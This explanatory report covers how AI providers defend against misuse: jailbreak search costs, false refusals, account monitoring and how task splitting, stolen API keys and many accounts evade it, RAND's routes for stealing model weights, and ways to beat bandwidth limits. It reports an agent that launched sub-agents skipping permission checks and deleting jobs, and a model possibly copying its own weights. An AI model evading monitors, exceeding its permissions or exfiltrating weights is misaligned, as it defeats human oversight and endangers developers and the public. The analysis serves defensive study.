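The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound for models on which the search found nothing, so the true cost could be much higher. It also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies.

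AISI's results for OpenAI's models show why that exclusion matters. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that AISI's testers had got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT model at the time in about six hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, summarises OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore resist every fixed combination that FAR.AI tried after launch, even though skilled testers working directly on the model had repeatedly broken its safeguards before launch.

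Anthropic's models have done better in tests that Anthropic published and partly commissioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes about 74 hours of attacks by the contractor Trajectory Labs, whose testers sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. They never got a working exploit, or code that uses a software flaw, from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one with the help of a less capable second model, which supplied the critical steps. This resembles the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues tested, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic calls jailbreaking these safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

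Safeguards face an easier test when no attacker is trying to evade them. Anthropic ran the model behind Fable 5 on a benchmark of browser exploits, and the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Nobody was trying to hide the purpose of those runs, so the result shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking. The first flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had already done some work by then.

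### The cost of false refusals

Developers can make any classifier catch more attacks by lowering the score at which it blocks, but it will then also block more harmless requests. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service blocks 500 of every million requests. Most of these are probably harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. If 20 in a million were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, 480 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

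Anthropic accepted a much higher rate with Fable 5. At launch, it said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Some of the mistakes were obvious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. Fable 5 later answered it normally.

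These refusals were partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only material in this margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Fixing a jailbreak can increase false refusals. The US directive that took Fable 5 offline in June followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during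 routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which would help developers decide when a fix is worth its drawbacks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however well it works, so the same jailbreak can become less serious as other tools improve, much as misuse uplift shrinks when weak models get better.

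### Why protection varies by subject

The same model can be well protected on one subject and poorly protected on another. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who simulate attacks), said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A classifier trained to detect weapons requests may not detect harmful requests on other subjects. AISI also considers subjects with fewer legitimate uses easier to protect, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

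Developers don't all protect the same subjects, and a new model can be harder to jailbreak on one subject but easier on others. Using an expert-guided search, Timm and colleagues found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but it still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional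 biologists could not use it for much of their research.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often do the same work, and a classifier can't determine from the text of a request whether a network's owner has agreed to a break-in. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 therefore sort activities by how much they help each side. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block ransomware and other malware, which offer defenders little. It also intends them to block break-in testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do routinely, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. It intends them to allow secure coding, fixing known flaws and analyzing past attacks.

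Anthropic moved one of these boundaries with Fable 5.1. The newer model's safeguards let any user search for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Some legitimate researchers also work on compiled programs, and the classifiers block them too.

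## Query limits, account bans and monitoring

Refusals and classifiers lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A provider can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets by capping requests, banning accounts and searching its records for misuse. Attackers can weaken these controls by using many accounts or by splitting a harmful task into requests that look harmless.

### Success within an attempt budget

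Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects the next. The chance of at least one success is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nm)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, n is the number of attempts an account can make before the provider bans it, and m is the number of accounts the attacker can use. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all nm attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^(nm), and the probability that at least one succeeds is P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nm).

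Cunningham and colleagues' test of Anthropic's newest classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so p, the chance of finding one per attempt, is about 0.000005. An attacker who gets 100 attempts on one account has about a 0.05% chance of finding such a vulnerability. The attacker would need about 137,000 attempts for a 50% chance, or about 1,370 accounts with 100 attempts each.

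| Accounts, with 100 attempts each | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 40% |
| 1,370 | 137,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 92% |

The ban after 100 attempts is an illustration, copied from NIST's limit for passwords. The bottom row is realistic for some attackers. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used in a distillation campaign, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

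The figures are rough because p is estimated from a single event. A standard 95% confidence interval allows a true rate about 40 times lower or 5.6 times higher. For even odds of success, an attacker could therefore need as few as 25,000 attempts or as many as 5.4 million, using between 250 and 54,000 accounts.

Real attempts are not independent either. An attacker gains little by repeating a failed prompt but can improve with each attempt by studying the model's replies. The rate also averages over participants of all skill levels. At the test's average pace of 114 attempts an hour, the 30 hours spent on the one vulnerability come to about 3,400 attempts, or 34 accounts. Singling out the one person who succeeded exaggerates how easy the task was, but a skilled attacker probably needs fewer attempts than the average suggests. Attackers can also practice on an open-weight model without using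 up any of the budget.

If a group shares the jailbreaks it finds, m has to include every member's accounts.

### What each control changes

Most of a provider's controls change one of the three terms in the formula.

| Control | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Fewer attempts per hour or day | Many accounts together can still send a lot |
| Account-level monitoring | Lower n, because bans come sooner | The attacker can spread the work over accounts |
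| After-the-fact review | Lower n, and less time to use a jailbreak | The harm may come before the review |
| Identity checks | Lower m, because accounts cost more | A stolen account has already passed |
| Vetted access for sensitive work | Lower p for everyone who is not vetted | A vetted account is worth stealing |
| Bug bounties and rapid patching | Lower p, because known jailbreaks stop working | Attackers can keep a jailbreak private |

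A rate limit without a ban only slows the attacker down. At 100 attempts a day per account, an attacker would need three years and nine months to reach a 50% chance of success with one account, but less than a day and a half with a thousand. Providers also can't set the limit very low, since a business may send thousands of legitimate requests a day.

Account-level monitoring examines a user's requests over time instead of judging each exchange alone. If it has a 1% chance of detecting each attempt at misuse, and the provider bans the account after a detection, the attacker gets about 100 attempts per account on average. Raising that chance to 10% cuts the average to 10, so the attacker needs ten times as many accounts to make the same number of attempts. Some automated attacks need very large numbers of queries, so an account's traffic pattern can reveal them even when no single query does.

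After-the-fact review means searching stored logs for misuse. The provider can use slower and more expensive analysis than it could while a customer waits for an answer. Some developers call this "offline monitoring", but the attacker is still online, because the provider runs the model and can cut off access.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a 186-page company document, explains one use for stored logs. Intruders have used customers' compromised accounts or API keys to attack those same customers, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This gives the company another reason for its 30-day storage of data, which it wants to extend to customers who had arranged for it to store nothing.

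Review also depends on how much of the traffic the provider checks. rud.is lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal use of its own models, which range from all of some agent traffic to 0.2% or less of other kinds. The attempt-budget formula can also be used to calculate the defender's chance of sampling a suspicious exchange. At a rate of 0.2%, a reviewer has an 18% chance of sampling at least one of 100 suspicious exchanges, and about a 50% chance if there are 350. After automated filtering, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 of these internal records a week.

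Identity checks raise the price of each account. An attacker would pay about $6,900 for 1,370 accounts at $5 each, and $137,000 at $100 each. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could borrow from the rules that make banks identify their customers. They add that opening and switching between many accounts can itself create a detectable pattern.

Criminals can get around identity checks, however. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated the opening of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The group also tricked real people into completing identity checks, then used the verified sessions. These weren't accounts for AI models, but an AI provider that adopted similar checks could expect similar fraud.

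Someone who steals an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software, avoids the checks altogether. The thief gets a paying customer's identity and usage limits, and the customer's normal traffic hides the thief's. If the provider disables the key, it also cuts off the customer.

Programmes for vetted customers let a provider keep p low for everybody else, but the exemptions need their own controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of users exempt from classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that outside cyber testers and some early partners also work with reduced safeguards. After AI models attacked real systems during such tests, the company asked every organisation that runs them on its pre-release models to commit to a set of security practices.

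Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, help only if the developer hears about a jailbreak before attackers use it. Anthropic combines its bounties with a search for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) concluded from the August document that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Criminals with similar skill could therefore have jailbreaks that the bounties missed. Anthropic aims to have an internal team that outperforms all its bounty participants combined.

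### Tasks split into harmless requests

The formula fits attackers who fail many times before they succeed, but it works poorly for covert attackers, who avoid refusals by asking only for small parts of a task. A man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues cite this case as a reason to judge a user's requests together.

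In one benchmark, a weak model without safeguards splits each task into parts and combines the answers, while a strong model with safeguards supplies the knowledge the weak one lacks.

The researchers produced the benchmark's 50 biology questions by having GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test to make them more dangerous. Only about 1% of the candidates passed the researchers' filters. One filter required several strong models to agree on the answer, but no expert had to confirm it, so some of the answers marked correct may be mistakes that the models share.

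The researchers then compared splitting with four ordinary jailbreak methods, allowing each method 12 requests to the strong model per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Best splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

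Splitting had its clearest advantage with GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, splitting did worse than an ordinary jailbreak. Stronger safeguards against jailbreaks may therefore push attackers towards splitting. The gains were smaller on a separate set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

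Splitting was also harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

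The researchers then tried judging users instead of single requests. A simple version reads only a user's latest requests, so an attacker can evade it by adding enough harmless ones to push the suspicious ones out of view. Their own version scores every request, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's history, and has a language model read them together. With the trained Llama Guard reading them, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. This suggests that detection depended on how well the model could connect the requests, as well as on whether it saw them together.

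Even the better detector produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's traffic. The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of a million users are harmful, it would flag 80 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people. A provider could not ban everyone flagged, but it could use the flags to decide whom to examine more closely.

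The benchmark is harder than real traffic in one way, because its harmless requests also came from splitting biology questions, whereas most of a provider's customers ask about other subjects. But the researchers also made it easier by assuming that the provider can link all of a person's requests. If someone sends 12 parts of a task from 12 accounts, each account has only one request, so account-level monitoring has no more information than a check on each exchange.

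### What Anthropic has caught

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total is a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one operation can lose thousands of accounts. The company's September threat report gives a better view of how misuse works. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they may not be typical.

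Nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, the company found no such misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may deter attackers, but Fable 5 launched only in June 2026, and the report counts only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

Several groups used stolen keys. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Both attackers had weeks of access, far more than a budget of 100 attempts would allow.

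The activist and the criminals were using Claude for hacking, which a classifier might recognise. Other operations would have looked ordinary in any single exchange. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of a normal role-playing app, and the conversations themselves showed neither the deception nor how it made money. Someone else used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers in ways meant to avoid European trade controls. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches.

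Bans often failed to keep people out. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers continued to reach Claude through partner services that stored no data, which left Anthropic with no logs to review. The platform also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

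Resellers like this one make account-level monitoring harder because many people may use one account. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to internet addresses shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. This supports Brown and colleagues' point that running many accounts can leave a trail.

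Stronger classifiers sometimes limited the help people could get from Claude. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its biology classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

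Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm, and their work could also have led to treatments. The company argues that a classifier can't determine a user's intent in such research, so the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This is consistent with the toxin cases, in which the text of the requests was not enough to establish intent. But under such programmes, legitimate researchers would depend on a company to decide which institutions to trust.

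Some of Anthropic's detections began with information from outside the company. It found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary network. Anthropic can't count the misuse it has missed, so neither it nor anyone else can calculate what share it catches.

### 133 million exchanges without biology classifiers

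Monitoring can also fail because some traffic bypasses it. AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers for use in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from these contractors. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

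A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no alert reached a reviewer. For these users, p depended only on the model's refusal training, and no biology flag could lead to a ban. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

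Anthropic still had transcripts to search, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check what the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses.

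The search is reassuring about open requests for weapons help, but it was less able to detect covert ones, because a check that flags individual transcripts could miss a task split across many of them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low", and said that similar undiscovered gaps are now more likely.

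### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Press reports from that month differ in some details from what Anthropic said in August, but both very probably describe the same event.

Bloomberg first reported on April 21 that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (summarised in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group had used it regularly since then, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond them (The Next Web, 2026).

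According to The Next Web's report on the August account, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key to reach several models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which was running without biology classifiers that block requests.

The press and company descriptions match on the model, the month and the route through a vendor. The length of access also matches, since Anthropic announced the model on April 7, two weeks before Bloomberg's report. The main difference is that the press described a forum group with at least one contractor in it, while the company mentioned only contractors. A contractor who shared access with friends would fit both descriptions. Two separate groups could have done the same thing in the same two weeks, but that would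 be a considerable coincidence.

Anthropic says it ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. It could end the access because nobody had taken the weights. But its monitoring had not caught the contractors in the preceding weeks. Their requests went through the vendor's systems instead of the ordinary customer API, according to rud.is, so that API's controls did not protect the model.

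## How model weights are stolen and how they are protected

The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview never had its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. Exfiltrating weights means copying them out of a developer's systems without permission. Until the copy is complete, a thief is still an online attacker, because they have to work inside a network the developer runs, logs and can disconnect.

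RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its widely used guide to preventing such thefts. RAND concentrates on weights partly because producing them accounts for most of the cost of building a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, while an engineer can memorise the design.

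### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or general methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the company has not fixed |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks logins |
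| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software the developer uses |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office, or an armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds sensitive information |
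| People | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Password guessing and cracking together make up one of the 38 attack vectors, so the security of a developer's weights depends partly on the strength of its passwords. Two of the AI-specific vectors copy a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the stored weights.

Attackers often combine several vectors, for example using a stolen password to enter the network and a software flaw to reach the machines that hold the weights. A company that fixes every software flaw can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup, and RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one group of vectors does not make up for gaps in another.

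RAND's experts scored how feasible each vector was for different attackers, assuming a typical technology company with only basic security. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for some state operations. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered these vectors.

The scores are rounded expert opinions from 2024. The experts agreed more about criminals than about states, and most considered the AI-specific attacks very uncertain. RAND thinks the scores may understate the threat, partly because many national security experts told it that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already built its hacking tools can also use them on another target at little extra cost, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to whether a state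 would attempt it.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and skills into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection a developer needs against the class with the same number and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
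|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, central key management, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant access to weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
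| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Encryption while weights are in use, hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware |

The same country can fall into both of the top classes. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that it reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The security a developer needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants the developer's model, as well as on how skilled the state's hackers are.

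From SL3 upwards, a developer has to assume that an attacker will get through some of its defences. One reason is the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard that a company can pass or fail.

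### Fewer people and fewer machines

Each copy of the weights gives an attacker another target. Under RAND's guidelines, developers should limit and monitor the copies on their networks from SL2 upward. At SL3, even authorised staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. For example, a researcher could run an experiment on the model without being able to download the weights.

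RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Copy-resistant software eases the conflict by letting more people work with the model without being able to take the weights.

Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. In the version described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

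Two-person approval works best when few people can request or approve access. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each authorised employee, and any two of them can approve a transfer together. The attacker has a 96% chance of compromising at least two employees if 100 are authorised, and about a 9% chance if 10 are. Two-person approval is also weaker if two employees conspire, or if the second person approves requests without checking them.

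Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on its staff's devices, which stops simple malware. The weight-security appendix of the company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, by rud.is's count, including divided networks and hourly login checks for people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have gaps.

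### Encryption while the model is running

Encrypting stored weights makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer at that point may be able to read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. Before the hardware gets the decryption key, it must prove that it is running approved software. An intruder with an administrator's password can still switch the machine off, but should not be able to copy the key or the decrypted weights.

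RAND includes confidential computing in SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use. It also can't stop every theft, because an attacker might get a malicious program approved or physically break into the chip.

RAND also recommends developing a device similar to the hardware security modules that protect passwords. It would run the model and return its answers without releasing the weights. Such a device is much harder to build than a password module, which only has to check a short string, because a large model may need many specialised chips working together.

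### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the transfer rate. At 1 MB a second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes about 12 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | All of it |
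| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 8.6% |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 0.09% |

The bandwidth limit gives the developer time to notice the transfer and cut the connection. At 1 MB/s, a thief who is cut off within a day gets less than a tenth of the weights, which would not run as a complete model. If the developer doesn't detect the transfer, the limit only delays the theft.

Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving its systems by May 2025 and called them one of its more experimental controls. It expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data normally left its systems.

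The limit must be high enough to let customers' traffic through. A token of English text averages roughly four bytes, so a group of machines that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out about 400 kB a second. A thief who could use that entire allowance would need 29 days to remove a terabyte, or about eight years if they used only 1% of it to avoid attention. Images, video and research data take up much more space than text, so machines that handle them need higher limits.

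RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some considered it incredibly useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND's SL4 guidelines put the limit in hardware because an intruder who takes over the software could otherwise raise it.

Compression weakens the protection. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a thief who cuts this to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. At 1 MB/s, the transfer then takes about three days instead of 12. A thief can also split the file among several connections. If a developer limits each of ten connections to 1 MB/s but doesn't limit the total, the thief needs just over a day for the full terabyte.

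Someone who carries a storage drive out of the building avoids the network limit. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumb, so RAND's higher security levels include searches for unauthorised devices and bans on bringing them near the machines. Developers sometimes have to move weights quickly between their own data centres, and an employee who can redirect such a transfer can steal the weights at its higher speed without using a drive.

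RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A state could therefore wait even three years, although newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one by then.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither fully met that level. The level applies to the companies and not to particular models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT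 Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company could guard its most powerful model better than its rating suggests.

Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reviewers without that access could miss both good defences and serious weaknesses, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may not mean much.

Anthropic's own August risk report supports the finding about states, so the finding does not depend on the reviewers' access. According to rud.is, the company designed its protections against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine new zero-days into an attack. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop them.

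Anthropic's 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider is broader than the phrase suggests. It includes anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Taken literally, this means Anthropic's standard doesn't cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights, even if they are unskilled hackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

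In 2025, Anthropic justified leaving targeted state attacks out of its weight security standard by saying further tests should confirm that the model would add little to those attackers' ability to do harm. That argument is harder to make for Mythos 5, whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access. thezvi complains that weight security is "still stuck" at the same standard.

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computers at several providers, some with less mature security than others, and attackers' abilities may improve faster than its defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as identity checks and other safeguards make it harder to misuse or copy a model through its API.

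Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more to protect their models and that the government should require them to. Any such requirement would have to balance security against the speed of research, because RAND's higher security levels make work much less convenient and productive.

### Insiders and past leaks

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An attacker can recruit an existing employee or get an accomplice hired. The SL2 measures are not designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

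The best-known leaks of weights happened after developers had given copies to outsiders. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the weights publicly within about two weeks. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its models, with performance close to GPT-4's. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own network. RAND's framework therefore covers models that run on another organisation's computers as well as those kept by the developer.

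AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now have some of the same permissions as employees. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs on the system. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents or that employee's use of AI, so it discovered them only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

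A model with this kind of access could in principle copy its own weights to an outside computer, a possibility Anthropic listed in its February 2026 risk report. thezvi doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from doing this. Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval would obstruct such a model much as they would a human thief, provided the model can't switch them off.

### When AI carries out the intrusion

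AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into a network. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme.

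AISI has measured how quickly models are improving at such attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

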